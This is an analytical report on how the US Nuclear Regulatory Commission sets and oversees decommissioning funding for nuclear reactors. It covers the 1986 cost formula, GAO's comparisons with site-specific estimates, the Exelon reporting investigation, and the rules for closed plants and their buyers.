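An investment adviser showed the workshop a Monte Carlo analysis of a hypothetical fund with a shortfall, simulating many possible paths for markets. Without new deposits, the fund's chance of reaching its target ranged from two in three down to one in a hundred, depending on how fast decommissioning costs rose.

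Borchardt also compared the industry's proposal with the terms Exelon had set when it was the one at risk. In 2010 Exelon transferred its closed Zion plant in Illinois to ZionSolutions, which would dismantle it. Exelon required a guarantee from ZionSolutions' parent, EnergySolutions, with no cap and no discount. ZionSolutions also had to maintain financial assurance worth 120% of the estimated cost, rising to 200% as the work went on. Commissioners Ostendorff and Svinicki thought the comparison was unfair because Zion was a pilot venture that called for unusual caution.

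The industry's figure of $100 million would be right if the parent paid it into the trust today, because the money could then grow. If the parent paid only when the reactor closed, $100 million would cover little more than half of the gap. The industry answered that the guarantee would increase each year, but a parent in financial trouble is the least likely to keep raising it. A larger guarantee would not help much if the parent were insolvent, but it would make a weakening parent fail the financial test sooner, while the parent might still be able to pay.

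The staff offered the commissioners three options: forbid discounts, allow them freely by changing the regulation, or allow them case by case with conditions. The staff recommended the third. Discounted guarantees would have been temporary, because a merchant owner would have had to pay the discounted amount into its fund within two years, and a utility within five. Neither could have used a discounted guarantee after closure.

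In February 2012 the commissioners rejected that recommendation three to two. Chairman Jaczko did not want to increase the risk to communities. Commissioner Magwood called it "a close call", because a company with assets worth six times the guarantee was unlikely to default over such sums. But he thought discounting a promise would turn the funds into "a financial fiction". He pointed out that if only a parent company's ability to pay mattered, owners could promise the entire cost of decommissioning.

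The vote concerned growth on the guarantee. Owners can still count growth on the money already in their funds, as the owner of Beaver Valley 1 has done.

### What the NRC may not demand

Paragraph (e)(2) of the funding regulation, 10 CFR 50.75, allows the NRC to review how fast an owner is building up its fund and to take further action case by case, including changing the owner's schedule of deposits. The NRC may act alone or with FERC and the state commission. The NRC staff interpret this as letting them change the timing of deposits but not demand a larger total than the regulation sets.

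Because of this limit, the NRC had little basis to object when Exelon replaced its own higher estimates for Braidwood and Byron with the formula minimum.

The NRC has also been reluctant to use its power over the timing of deposits. Its guidance suggests a yearly deposit roughly equal to the amount still missing divided by the years left on the licence. An owner with $300 million to collect over 20 years would deposit about $15 million a year. But by 2009 the staff had never tried to hold an owner strictly to this schedule. They deferred to state commissions and FERC, because federal law leaves electricity rates to those bodies and the NRC trusted their record. The staff knew of one preliminary decision that had disallowed $12 million in costs, and the parties later settled that case.

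When a utility is collecting decommissioning money slowly, its rate regulator normally decides whether it should collect faster. That seems reasonable where the regulator is paying attention and can raise rates, but it gives the NRC less influence over how much each generation of customers pays.

### Enforcement over faulty reports

The NRC gives an owner that honestly reports a shortfall time to correct it, but filing inaccurate information may violate a separate regulation that requires information for the NRC to be complete and accurate. GAO counted three cases between 2009 and early 2012 in which the NRC used its enforcement process over deficient funding reports, but did not name the owners. NRC officials told GAO that enforcement worked, partly because the process makes an apparent violation public.

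In the best-documented example, NRC staff calculated the minimums themselves during the 2009 review and found that Exelon had reported lower amounts for 23 reactors, including some that had already closed. Investigators opened a case in September 2010 and obtained the company's spreadsheets by subpoena.

The NRC set out the findings in a letter to Exelon in January 2013. In 2003 Exelon calculated site-specific figures below the formula minimum but did not report them. From 2005 it reported such figures and stated that they were above the minimum. The spreadsheets for 2005 and 2007 also contained the correct formula amounts.

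| Funding report | Reactors with a reported amount below what the NRC allowed |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 23 |
| 2006 | 11 |
| 2007 | 23 |
| 2009 | 23 |

The investigators concluded that an executive and a manager appeared to have done this deliberately. In the February 2009 email, the executive had written that a site-specific estimate must be higher than the formula minimum. When investigators asked the manager whether an owner could report an estimate below that minimum, he answered "no". Exelon's 2011 report used amounts that appeared to follow the regulation.

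Exelon denied that it had broken the rules, deliberately or otherwise, and made its case to the NRC at a closed conference on 30 April 2013. A spokeswoman said the company had "acted in good faith", Utility Dive reported. The possible penalties included a fine of $144,000 a day. Less than three weeks before the conference, Exelon had filed its *Amended 2011 Report on Status of Decommissioning Funding for Reactors* (2013), which also corrected an earlier answer to the NRC. In June the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, subpoenaed documents on Exelon's decommissioning reports and funding.

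The case was still open that autumn. Exelon told investors it expected the NRC's findings by the end of the year, although a government shutdown might delay them. It also said that the NRC had not questioned the current state of its funds.

The low figures probably could not have hidden a shortfall for long, because NRC staff calculate each minimum independently. That makes it harder to explain why Exelon could file three reports with low figures before the one that led to the investigation. The NRC wrote in its letter that the 2009 figures were of particular concern because the total shortfall was significant, which suggests that similar errors attracted less attention when the funds were healthier.

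### Whether the NRC has been too lenient

GAO recommended in 2003 that the NRC set criteria for acting against owners who were not saving enough. The NRC then wrote guidance on when staff should ask for more information, but in 2012 it still decided case by case what to do if the answers were unsatisfactory. The NRC told GAO that, in its experience, the system had been adequate to ensure that owners obtained the money when they needed it, and the NRC (2013) defended the system again in a letter to Representative Edward Markey.

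Dave Kraft, head of the watchdog group Nuclear Energy Information Service, told WNIJ (2013) that regulators should be more vigilant about what owners report. He said that if the money ran out, the taxpayers or electricity customers at that time would have to pay.

After 2009, nearly all of the shortfalls disappeared within about three years, which reflects well on the NRC. Rising markets helped, as the industry's funds grew by 29% between the end of 2008 and the end of 2010. Had share prices kept falling, the NRC would have had to decide what to do with owners who missed their deadlines, the part of the process with the fewest written rules.

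Exelon's contract for Zion was much stricter, giving ZionSolutions 30 days to report a shortfall and another 90 to correct it. The NRC had reason to allow more time, because a reactor with 20 years left to run needs less urgent action than one already spending its fund. Letting guarantees end as soon as a fund met the requirement was harder to justify. If Exelon had needed a margin above the requirement before cancelling its guarantees for Braidwood 1, Braidwood 2 and Byron 2, those reactors might have kept some protection through their next shortfall.

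## How well the formula predicts real costs

Exelon cleared its 2015 shortfalls at Braidwood and Byron partly by replacing its own cost estimates with the formula minimum, which was 61% to 67% of those estimates. The rules allowed this, but a decommissioning fund has to cover the actual cost of the work, so the formula's accuracy matters.

Auditors and NRC staff have mostly tested the formula against site-specific estimates, which are plentiful but are also forecasts. The actual cost of a finished project would be a better test, but few large reactors have been dismantled.

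### GAO's comparison of 12 reactors

For its 2012 report, GAO looked for reactors that had a formula amount and a site-specific estimate calculated in the same year. It obtained both figures for 12. The estimates exclude anything the formula doesn't cover, so the two figures are for the same work. GAO did not name the reactors. The table lists them in order of coverage, with amounts in millions of dollars.

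| Year | Formula | Site-specific estimate | Estimate minus formula | Share covered by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 474 | 836 | 362 | 57% |
| 2008 | 346 | 538 | 192 | 64% |
| 2008 | 346 | 488 | 142 | 71% |
| 2008 | 385 | 504 | 119 | 76% |
| 2008 | 554 | 725 | 171 | 76% |
| 2002 | 355 | 420 | 65 | 84% |
| 2010 | 447 | 525 | 78 | 85% |
| 2010 | 616 | 711 | 94 | 87% |
| 2002 | 355 | 390 | 35 | 91% |
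| 2008 | 503 | 499 | −4 | 101% |
| 2006 | 478 | 469 | −9 | 102% |
| 2008 | 521 | 506 | −15 | 103% |

The formula covered 83% of the estimated cost on average, but 76% or less for five reactors. Its largest overestimate was $15 million, while its largest underestimate was $362 million.

The formula gives the same amount for reactors of the same type and size in the same region. Two pairs of reactors have identical formula amounts, but the owners' estimates differ by $50 million in one pair and $30 million in the other. The formula cannot reflect such differences because it uses so few facts about each reactor.

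GAO compared only 12 of the 104 reactors then operating. It used those for which it could get data rather than a random sample, so they may not be typical. For eight of them, the owner had made the estimate less than seven years before the original licence was due to expire, when it probably knew more about the site than most owners do. The matching pairs may also be twin reactors at the same plants, in which case GAO had fewer than 12 independent cases. The comparison therefore shows that the formula can fall far short of an owner's estimate, but not how often it does.

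GAO cited a comparison of 34 reactors by the NRC's inspector general, in which site-specific estimates exceeded the formula amount by as much as $312 million. More recently, the formula amount for Beaver Valley 1 was only about 60% of the owner's estimate. But the estimates in funding reports are a biased sample, because owners may not use an estimate below the formula minimum.

GAO also graded the formula against its own cost-estimating guide. The formula did fairly well on credibility and documentation and less well on completeness and accuracy. The NRC said its 25% contingency came from Department of Energy guidance for large construction projects, but GAO found that the guidance gives 25% for small ones. GAO also could not consistently reproduce the NRC's labour and energy factors. Only the practice most important here received the lowest grade, "not met", because the NRC had never documented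 or explained the differences between formula amounts and actual costs.

### What "the bulk" means

The NRC said in 1988 that the formula would cover the bulk of the funds, but it did not say how much counts as the bulk. Whether the formula met that standard for GAO's 12 reactors depends on the threshold. It covered more than half of the funds for all 12, but less than 80% for five and less than 90% for eight.

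GAO recommended that the NRC define the term. Borchardt refused on the agency's behalf, writing that the formula was only one part of a comprehensive system, which also included yearly adjustments and a detailed estimate late in a plant's life. He suggested that the NRC's review of the formula should instead consider how the amount relates to the range of expected costs. GAO replied that it had not asked for a precise definition and would accept his approach if the NRC stated what the relationship should be.

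Borchardt and GAO also disagreed about whether the formula is a cost estimate. Borchardt called it a "reference level" for planning and argued that a precise figure is not worth having decades before the work, when the uncertainties are so large. GAO considered the minimum amount needed to decommission a reactor a cost estimate by definition. The NRC's own guidance seemed to support GAO. It discussed the formula amount under the heading "Decommissioning Cost Estimates" and described it as an approximation of what the work would cost. Representative Markey pointed this out in a question that Macfarlane (2012) answered as the NRC's chair.

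Calling the formula's result a reference level rather than an estimate affects whether anyone can hold the NRC to it. An auditor can show that an estimate was wrong by comparing it with the eventual bill, but it is hard to see what would show that a reference level was wrong, especially if the NRC won't say how much of the cost the level should cover.

A year later, Leeds (2013), then head of the NRC's reactor office, told the commissioners in *Staff Findings on the Table of Minimum Amounts* that the formula represents "the low end of the range of decommissioning costs". That is clearer than "the bulk", but an owner whose plant is at the high end would also want to know how wide the range is.

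### The laboratory's revised formula

Leeds was relying on a study that the NRC had commissioned in 2009. In 2006, the commissioners had told the staff to review the formula in about 2011, when they expected to have more cost data. The staff again chose Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which reviewed 27 site-specific estimates and four completed projects: Trojan in Oregon, Rancho Seco in California, Maine Yankee, and Haddam Neck in Connecticut.

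It then proposed a new formula, which Dusaniwskyj (2013), an NRC economist, presented at a public meeting.

| | Current formula (1986 dollars) | Laboratory's proposal (2010 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressurized-water reactor, 3,400 MWt or more | $105 million | $494 million |
| Boiling-water reactor, 3,400 MWt or more | $135 million | $523 million |
| Weight of labour | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Weight of energy | 0.13 | 0.06 |
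| Weight of burial | 0.22 | 0.17 |

NRC staff applied the current formula and the laboratory's proposed one to all 104 reactors. On average, the proposed formula gave amounts 6.8% higher for pressurized-water reactors and 15.4% lower for boiling-water reactors, because the laboratory found a much smaller difference between the two types. In the current table, the base amount for a large boiling-water reactor is 29% higher than for a large pressurized-water reactor. The proposal reduces that gap to 6%. But no large boiling-water reactor had finished decommissioning, so the laboratory had no final costs to support lowering the amount for that type.

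According to Dusaniwskyj's slides, the laboratory chose figures for its two reference reactors in the "low end to below average" of the costs it had reviewed, with more emphasis on actual costs where it had them. The close match with the old formula, which was based on studies from around 1980, therefore shows that the old formula was also near the low end. It doesn't show that the old formula was close to the cost of a typical reactor, and it is compatible with the large gaps that GAO found.

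The two formulas' results may also have changed by different amounts since then, because the laboratory gave more weight to labour and less to burial. Between 2012 and 2024, the minimum for a large boiling-water reactor in the Midwest rose by only 3%, because a lower burial factor offset much of the rise in labour costs. With the laboratory's weights, and assuming no change in energy costs, it would have risen by about 28%. If the laboratory's formula started 15% below the current one, it would now be about 5% above it. This rough calculation suggests that a match in 2013 is weak evidence that the formula is adequate now.

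### Why the NRC kept the old formula

Leeds recommended no change, reasoning that the two formulas gave similar enough results and that the existing one served its purpose of setting a common minimum early in a plant's life. He argued that raising the minimum significantly would make some owners provide more money than they needed. The others would still have to pay the full cost, and a site-specific estimate would show them that cost before closure. He added that no reactor owner had ever failed to complete decommissioning for lack of funds.

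He also dealt with two costs that the formula leaves out, property taxes and the removal of contaminated soil. The NRC staff had told a public meeting in March 2011 that these omissions concerned them. By 2013 they had decided that both costs vary too much between sites to belong in a general formula. They considered property taxes significant only if the owner stores the plant for many years. For soil, they pointed to a new rule on surveying for underground radioactivity and keeping records of it, announced in the Federal Register's *Decommissioning Planning* (2011). The owner must include both costs in its site-specific estimate.

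The worry about demanding too much is reasonable, because no single formula can suit all the reactors in GAO's table. To cover the most expensive case, the NRC would have had to raise the formula by 76%. It would then have required the reactor with the highest coverage to have funding of about 1.8 times its own cost estimate.

But that is a better argument against raising the formula amount than against asking every owner for its own estimate. Nearly all owners reportedly have one already, so the extra work would be modest. Owners could choose convenient assumptions, and merchant owners in particular might prefer a low figure. The low figures in Exelon's funding reports from 2005 to 2009 show why the NRC needs a floor that owners cannot adjust. The NRC could keep the formula as that floor, also require an estimate, and set the target at the higher of the two.

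The industry supported Leeds's conclusion. In *Table of Minimum Decommissioning Funding in 10 C.F.R. § 50.75 (c)*, written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, Andersen (2013) pointed to six reactors that had completed decommissioning since the mid-1990s, except for disposing of their spent fuel. He considered them a hard test of the system because most had closed well before their licences expired, and several had agreed to meet state clean-up standards much stricter than the NRC's. All six owners dismantled their reactors promptly, without waiting for the radioactivity to decay, and had enough money to pay for the work.

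Nobody at the NRC's public meeting in February 2013 asked for a different formula either, although the New York attorney general's office, which had opposed discounted guarantees, was represented there.

Andersen's six reactors are good evidence that owners pay for decommissioning, but much weaker evidence that the formula is accurate. Leeds acknowledged that the four plants in the laboratory's study all belonged to utilities with access to customers' money. A utility that can keep charging customers after closure could finish decommissioning even if the formula had set the minimum far too low. No large merchant plant had completed decommissioning by then, so the record did not cover the owners for whom a low minimum is most dangerous.

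### The inspector general's repeated criticism

The NRC's inspector general first warned in 2000 that the formula might be outdated and recommended that the agency reconsider whether the formula was reasonable. A follow-up audit in 2006 found that owners' estimates were generally higher than the formula amounts and recommended updating the formula to account for the relationship between the two.

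In a 2016 audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General criticised the agency for ignoring its own research. Under the NRC's principles, regulations should be based on the best available knowledge from research and operating experience. The laboratory had updated its cost estimates in the mid-1990s and proposed a new formula in 2011, but the NRC had changed nothing either time. Staff told the auditors that Leeds's paper validated the original studies. That seems too strong, since the laboratory's revised formula was set low on purpose. The commissioners had not formally responded to the paper, which Leeds had sent them for information.

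The audit's most striking example is also its least reliable. An owner told the auditors that the formula gave $600 million for a site where its own estimate for the radiological work was $2.2 billion. NRC staff objected that the $600 million was for one reactor, while the $2.2 billion covered several and included the cost of meeting state rules on waste. The auditors kept the example because the staff gave them no evidence for the objection. If the staff were right and the site had two similar reactors, the formula amount would cover about 55% of the estimate, and with three it would cover about 82%. Both figures are within or very close to the range GAO found, whereas the audit's 27% is far below it.

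This time the auditors recommended a documented analysis of three options: updating the formula, replacing it with a range of amounts based on reactor power, or requiring site-specific estimates. The inspector general has since closed the recommendation, presumably because the office accepted the staff's analysis, but the formula has not changed.

### What finished plants can tell us

The formula is difficult to check against what owners have actually spent, because they have no duty to disclose the final cost once a licence ends. When a total is available, it usually includes spent fuel storage, demolition of clean buildings and other work outside the NRC's definition of decommissioning. Leeds wrote that separating these costs from decommissioning costs was often difficult or impossible, and his paper gives no dollar totals for the four finished plants.

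It does explain why two of them were unusual. Trojan was the laboratory's reference reactor for the 1978 study, so its actual cost is a very direct test of the formula. Its decommissioning was cheap, apparently because burial prices were low and the owner removed the reactor vessel and most of the parts inside it in one piece. At Haddam Neck, contaminated soil added significantly to the final cost. Owners of similar reactors could have either experience, and the formula has no term for soil.

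Better data should now exist, because since March 2013 the yearly reports on closed reactors have had to include total spending. The reports continue until decommissioning is nearly complete, so an owner's last report should show nearly the full cost. GAO hoped the NRC would use these figures to check whether the formula covers the bulk of the cost. Leeds wrote his paper only three months after the first of these reports were due and relied on the four older projects. No later NRC review appears to compare the formula with the final costs of plants finished since then.

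According to the 2016 audit, a public NRC information sheet from May 2015 put the usual cost of decommissioning a reactor at $300 million to $400 million. The average required amount for an operating reactor was much higher, about $540 million at the end of 2016. The site-specific estimates suggest that this gap arose because the sheet was out of date, rather than because the formula required far more than a typical project costs.

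### Whether the later estimate comes in time

The case for a low minimum depends heavily on the site-specific estimate made about five years before closure. Leeds explained that this estimate then becomes the amount the owner must provide.

Five years is a short time to raise a large sum. In GAO's most extreme case, the estimate was $362 million above the formula amount. The table below shows how much the owner would have to deposit each year to make up the difference, assuming that the fund was on course to hold exactly the formula amount at closure and that new deposits grew at 2% a year.

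| Years before closure when the owner starts | Yearly deposit ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 6 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 70 |

A regulated utility could probably raise $70 million a year from its customers. This would be unfair to customers in the last five years, since earlier customers had used the plant for much longer. A merchant owner would have to cover the gap at once, with cash or a guarantee.

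Either owner could also plan a long period of safe storage. At 2% a year, $474 million grows to $836 million in about 29 years, not counting the cost of looking after the plant. If the formula's estimate is too low, the result may therefore be delayed dismantling more often than an abandoned site. Delay is a much milder failure, but the plant's neighbours would wait decades longer for the clean-up.

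Licence extensions have made the problem less urgent. Nine of the 12 owners in GAO's table had already renewed their licences, which gave them another 20 years to save. But GAO warned that the same gap could reappear a few years before the new closing dates if the formula did not change.

The timetable works less well when a plant closes unexpectedly, because the owner can then submit its estimate up to two years after closure, when the plant is no longer earning money. Most of the six finished reactors had closed early, according to Andersen's letter.

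When Exelon announced in 2020 that Byron 2 would close the following year, it had known for more than five years that its own cost estimate was well above the formula amount, but the rules had let it save towards the lower target. Its next funding report did reveal the shortfall, but only a few months before the reactor was due to shut down.

### The amount for new reactors

The NRC has already dropped the generic table for some new reactors. It completed its Part 53 licensing rules in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Part 53 is open to both new and established reactor technologies, but companies can still apply under the older rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

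An owner licensed under Part 53 must base its funding on a site-specific estimate from the start. eCFR's *Financial assurance for decommissioning* requires the NRC to approve the proposed amount and the owner to adjust it every year. eCFR's *Cost estimates for decommissioning* lists what the estimate must include, from engineering and labour to transport and disposal. The estimate must also cover decontaminating the plant's surroundings, so it should include the soil contamination that the old formula omits. eCFR's *Reporting and recordkeeping requirements* imposes much the same reporting duty as for older reactors, including a new preliminary estimate about five years before closure.

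Borchardt argued nearly the opposite in 2012, saying that the uncertainties outweighed the benefits of a precise estimate early in a plant's life. Part 53 avoids the formula's worst weakness, which is that an owner can spend decades saving towards a figure it knows is too low. It also removes the formula's minimum amount. Many of the new designs have never been built, let alone dismantled, so the required amount will depend on the owner's forecast and on how well the NRC can judge it.

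In July 2026 the NRC proposed going further with a draft rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would allow design-specific estimates for certain new reactors licensed under the older rules, even if the estimates are lower than the amount in the table. The change is meant for reactors other than the large light-water ones on which the table was based. The NRC proposed similar changes to Part 53, which currently accepts only site-specific estimates. Comments were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). A news report reposted in NukeWorker's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* said the NRC expected to issue the final rule in December.

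The table is a poor fit for small reactors. Because the base amount stops falling at 1,200 MWt, a 200 MWt pressurized-water reactor in the Midwest with no compact disposal site would need about $457 million at 2024 prices, as much as a reactor with six times its output. A design-specific estimate would probably be much lower, and a developer could use it for many sites. But it would miss costs specific to each site, and any error in it would affect every reactor of that design.

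None of these changes would affect the minimum for the 94 reactors now operating, which still comes from the 1986 table.

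## Reports and funding after a reactor shuts down

The 1986 table matters much less once a reactor closes. The owner must then compare its fund with a site-specific cost estimate, report every year, and cover any shortfall immediately instead of within two or five years.

### From the formula to the estimate

According to *Nuclear Decommissioning Profile USA* (Bah, 2023), an owner that decides to close a reactor must notify the NRC within 30 days. Within two years of the closure, it must file a plan with a schedule and a site-specific cost estimate. It can start taking the plant apart 90 days after filing, without needing the NRC to approve the plan.

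The owner gets access to the fund in stages. It can spend up to 3% on planning, another 20% once the 90 days have passed, and the rest once the NRC has the site-specific estimate. Each withdrawal must pay for legitimate decommissioning work and leave enough money to put the reactor into safe storage and keep it there.

The regulations do not make clear whether the formula amount remains the minimum after a reactor closes. In 2020 an NRC working group recommended guidance under which the minimum would apply only until the owner certified that the reactor had permanently closed and that the fuel had been removed from it. After that, an owner whose estimate was below the formula amount would have to explain why. The change is sensible, since an estimate made just before the work should be better than a formula from 1986, but it also removes the one figure that the owner cannot influence.

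The yearly report covers spending, the fund's balance and the estimated remaining cost. That estimate must reflect any difference between actual and estimated costs for the work done that year, so an overrun should show up within months. If the fund, 2% real growth and any other guarantees do not cover the remaining cost, the owner must provide financial assurance for the shortfall in the same report.

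Reactors that close early are an exception. Kock told the commissioners that the NRC decides case by case how long the owner of such a reactor has to collect the missing money, taking the owner's finances into account. Many recent closures have been early, so this exception could matter more than the rule.

### The 23 closed reactors in 2025

All 23 reactors in decommissioning passed the 2025 review. Their funds held about $11.5 billion, and the remaining costs in the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 2* total about $9.6 billion. Fifteen reactors had more money than they still needed. The table gives no balance for two small reactors at Vallecitos in California, which got a new owner in March 2025. That owner has put cash into a trust.

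The other six had less than the remaining cost. Amounts in the table below are in millions of dollars, and the last column is a simple calculation that assumes the owner spends nothing in the meantime.

| Reactor | Expected completion | Fund at end of 2024 | Remaining cost | Years of 2% growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1 | 2032 | 3 | 28 | 110 |
| Peach Bottom 1 | 2034 | 179 | 259 | 19 |
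| San Onofre 2 | 2053 | 1,221 | 1,248 | 1 |
| Three Mile Island 2 | 2056 | 795 | 843 | 3 |
| Duane Arnold | 2080 | 694 | 744 | 4 |
| Three Mile Island 1 | 2081 | 633 | 892 | 17 |

Growth in the funds could plausibly close the last four gaps, although upkeep during storage would slow it. That growth cannot close the first two gaps in time. At Fermi 1 in Michigan, the utility group DTE Energy has guaranteed $35 million to cover a gap of about $24 million.

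Peach Bottom 1 in Pennsylvania would still be about $41 million short in 2034. Its owner, Constellation, relies on a non-bypassable charge on electricity customers, which can rise to cover the shortfall. The reactor closed in 1974, so customers may be paying for its clean-up 60 years later. Both reactors shut down before the NRC began requiring decommissioning funds in 1988, so they are weak evidence of how well the current system works for newer plants.

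### Exemptions for spent fuel and site restoration

The NRC can exempt an owner from the rule that decommissioning money may be spent only on radiological work. Owners usually ask for an exemption to pay for spent fuel storage or site restoration.

The Department of Energy has a legal duty to take spent fuel but has nowhere to put it, so owners store it at their plants and sue the government for the cost. Bah reports that the government had paid them about $9 billion by 2020 and that the department expected to owe another $30.9 billion. The government compensates owners after they have spent the money. A closed plant earns nothing in the meantime, so its trust fund is the obvious source of cash.

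The NRC grants an exemption only if the owner shows that the fund will still cover all the radiological work, and it can revoke the exemption if that stops being true. In December 2021, for example, the agency let the dismantling company Holtec use the Palisades fund for both purposes without giving prior notice (NRC, *Holtec Decommissioning International, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant*, 2021). The exemption would take effect once Holtec had bought the plant.

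Citizen groups have objected to this practice for years. In their *Comments on Nuclear Regulatory Commission Draft Regulatory Basis for Decommissioning Power Reactors* (2017), Citizens Awareness Network, Nuclear Information and Resource Service and several other groups asked the NRC to stop granting exemptions or to make owners replace the assurance they used up. They also complained that owners did not have to account in detail for their spending to the states whose customers had paid into the funds.

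According to these groups, owners had asked to recover property taxes and the cost of lawyers and lobbying. NRC staff have since said they never received an exemption request for anything except spent fuel and site restoration. Part of the disagreement may be about labels, because standard cost estimates include some property taxes under spent fuel management, though that explanation fits lobbying less well.

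At public meetings in 2020, people made two further suggestions to the NRC's working group. One was to ban exemptions so that any money left at the end could go back to customers. The other was to make owners who had paid for fuel storage from the fund return the government's compensation to it. The working group rejected both, saying that the law required case-by-case decisions on exemptions and that there was no safety reason to keep "extra" money in a fund that already covered the radiological work.

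The second argument depends on how accurate the cost estimate is. If the estimate is right, the surplus is extra money, and the NRC has little power to settle who should fairly get it. If the estimate is too low, the surplus is the owner's margin for error. The NRC can revoke an exemption when costs rise, but by then the owner may already have spent the money.

### Companies that buy closed plants

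Until 2010, the utilities that had run the closed reactors kept the licences during decommissioning. The NRC's working group described four arrangements now in use.

| Arrangement | Who holds the licence during the work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The owner does the work | The owner | Humboldt Bay |
| The owner hires a contractor | The owner | Fort Calhoun, San Onofre |
| Temporary transfer | A dismantling company, which later hands the site back | Zion, La Crosse |
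| Permanent sale | A dismantling company, which also takes the land and the spent fuel | Vermont Yankee, Oyster Creek, Pilgrim |

In the last two, the dismantling company gets the trust fund and takes on the risk of cost overruns. By Bah's count, specialist companies had taken over 10 of the 24 reactors then in decommissioning. The main buyers are Holtec, which also makes containers for spent fuel; NorthStar, a demolition company; and EnergySolutions, which owns the Utah disposal site.

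These companies promise to work much faster than the former owners would have. At the end of 2020, the expected completion date for Kewaunee in Wisconsin was 2073. EnergySolutions has since taken over the plant, and the date is now 2031. This is good for the neighbours, and the NRC no longer has to rely on half a century of assumed growth. But the fund also has less time to grow, and at 2% a year the money would have more than doubled over those 42 years.

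Some of the new schedules have slipped. At the end of 2020, Oyster Creek in New Jersey and Pilgrim in Massachusetts were both due for completion in 2025. Four years later, Oyster Creek was due in 2029 and Pilgrim in 2031, so neither plant was any closer to its completion date. Delays add costs because the company must keep paying for staff and security. Even so, at the end of 2024 each plant's fund held at least $200 million more than the remaining radiological cost.

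Critics worry that the buyer is typically a limited-liability company with few assets besides the plant and its fund. Fortune reported that several state attorneys general and nuclear experts feared such companies would drain the funds, go bankrupt and leave the work unfinished. Gregory Jaczko, the former NRC chairman who had voted against discounted guarantees, asked whether the companies would walk away and leave taxpayers with the cost.

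Holtec International says on its website that if it went bankrupt, the independent trustee would still hold the fund, a court would reorganise the company, and a new owner might take over. The NRC's working group took a similar view. It pointed out that bankruptcy does not release a company from the NRC's rules, and found that the funds had been protected and sufficient in earlier bankruptcies.

This is a good answer if the company fails because of some other part of its business, since the trustee can keep creditors away from the money. It is much weaker if the company fails because the clean-up has cost more than the fund holds, since the trustee cannot add to the fund. Such an overrun is the most obvious way for a company with only one project to fail.

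The working group also considered a suggestion to require more backing from limited-liability companies. It decided the existing rules were enough, since every owner must update its estimate regularly and cover any shortfall. If a shortfall appeared, the company could slow the work to let the fund grow, the NRC could revoke a spending exemption, or the company could use the government's compensation for spent fuel. None of these brings in new money from a parent company, and they work best if the NRC notices the problem while there is still plenty in the fund.

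Lordan-Perret, Sloan and Rosner (2021), in *Decommissioning the U.S. nuclear fleet*, looked at what would happen if all that failed. Bah summarises their analysis. They consider four ways in which a fund could prove too small: a cost overrun, an accident, a bankruptcy and a fall in the markets. If the owner is bankrupt, there are two main ways to recover the money:

- The state could sue the parent company. This would probably fail because of limited liability.
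- A federal body such as the Environmental Protection Agency could use the Superfund law on contaminated sites, which can make past as well as present owners pay.

The Superfund route is more promising, since a company that sold its plant might still be liable for the clean-up. But the former owner may no longer exist, or may be hard to collect from if it was a public utility. If the former owner can't be made to pay, the federal Superfund trust, which Bah describes as taxpayer-funded, would pay instead.

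The NRC could reduce this risk by asking for a parent company guarantee or a bond when it approves a sale, as Exelon did when it handed over Zion. Sales would become more expensive and probably less common, but that tradeoff seems reasonable when the buyer has no other assets, because otherwise neither the former owner nor the buyer's parent would have promised to cover an overrun.

### Who watches the spending

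After the NRC found that owners had misused money from four funds, its inspector general hired the consultancy Crowe to assess the agency's oversight. *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment* (Nuehring, 2025) reported the results.

The misused amounts were $57,000 at Palisades, $84,000 at Pilgrim, $62,000 at Oyster Creek and $63,000 at Indian Point. The total of $266,000 is less than 0.01 per cent of what those funds held at the end of 2024. All four sites belonged to Holtec, so the cause may have been a company-wide accounting practice. Inspectors may also have found one case and then known what to look for at the company's other sites.

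The inspectors found all four cases during routine visits. They had no financial background or training, so it is hard to know what they missed. In 2020, the NRC's working group recommended joint training for inspectors and financial analysts, and proposed spot checks of spending at closed reactors. Five years later, NRC staff told Crowe that they rarely used spot checks.

Crowe also compared what owners spent with what they had estimated, using the yearly reports from 2020 to 2024. Of 70 reports, 62 had enough information.

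| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spending below the estimate | 13 | 21% |
| Spending above the estimate, with a reasonable explanation | 38 | 61% |
| Spending above the estimate, with no explanation | 11 | 18% |

In seven of the 11 unexplained cases, spending was at least 25% over the estimate, the level at which NRC staff normally investigate. The staff ask the owner for more information and generally accept the answer.

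Reports showed spending above the estimate almost four times as often as spending below it. Overspending in one year does not always mean that the whole project will cost more, because the owner may have done some of the work early, and Crowe accepted timing as one explanation. But if timing were the main cause, one would expect the two kinds of report to be about equally common. The imbalance is a reason to doubt that the "extra" money in a fund is really extra when an owner asks for an exemption.

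Owners of closed reactors generally don't have to tell the NRC before they withdraw money from their decommissioning funds, but two have licences that require it. NRC staff knew of only one, so they thought a list of such licences was unnecessary until Crowe found the other. The notice Crowe examined gave no purpose beyond a general reference to radiological decommissioning.

Nuehring still concluded that the NRC's oversight was adequate. He suggested closer reviews of spending, financial training for inspectors, written procedures and a list of licences with special conditions. NRC staff replied that writing down their procedures would take more effort than it was worth. The NRC Office of the Inspector General made no formal recommendations, so unlike after the 2016 audit, it has none to track and close.

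The small sums involved partly support Nuehring's conclusion. However, the NRC's financial analysts mainly check whether enough money is left, and its inspectors mainly check whether the work is safe. Neither group is responsible for reviewing an owner's invoices.

### Restarting a closed reactor

The rules are written for reactors that stay closed. Three owners are now trying to reopen theirs: Holtec at Palisades, Constellation at Three Mile Island 1 (now the Crane Clean Energy Center), and NextEra at Duane Arnold. The Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion for the three projects (McDermott, 2026, *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*). No commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after starting decommissioning.

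Palisades is the closest to restarting. Plumer (2026) reported in *U.S. to Lend $1.9 Billion to Restart a Shuttered Nuclear Plant* that Holtec had begun the process of loading fuel by September 2026. Constellation is aiming to restart its reactor in 2027, and NextEra in early 2029.

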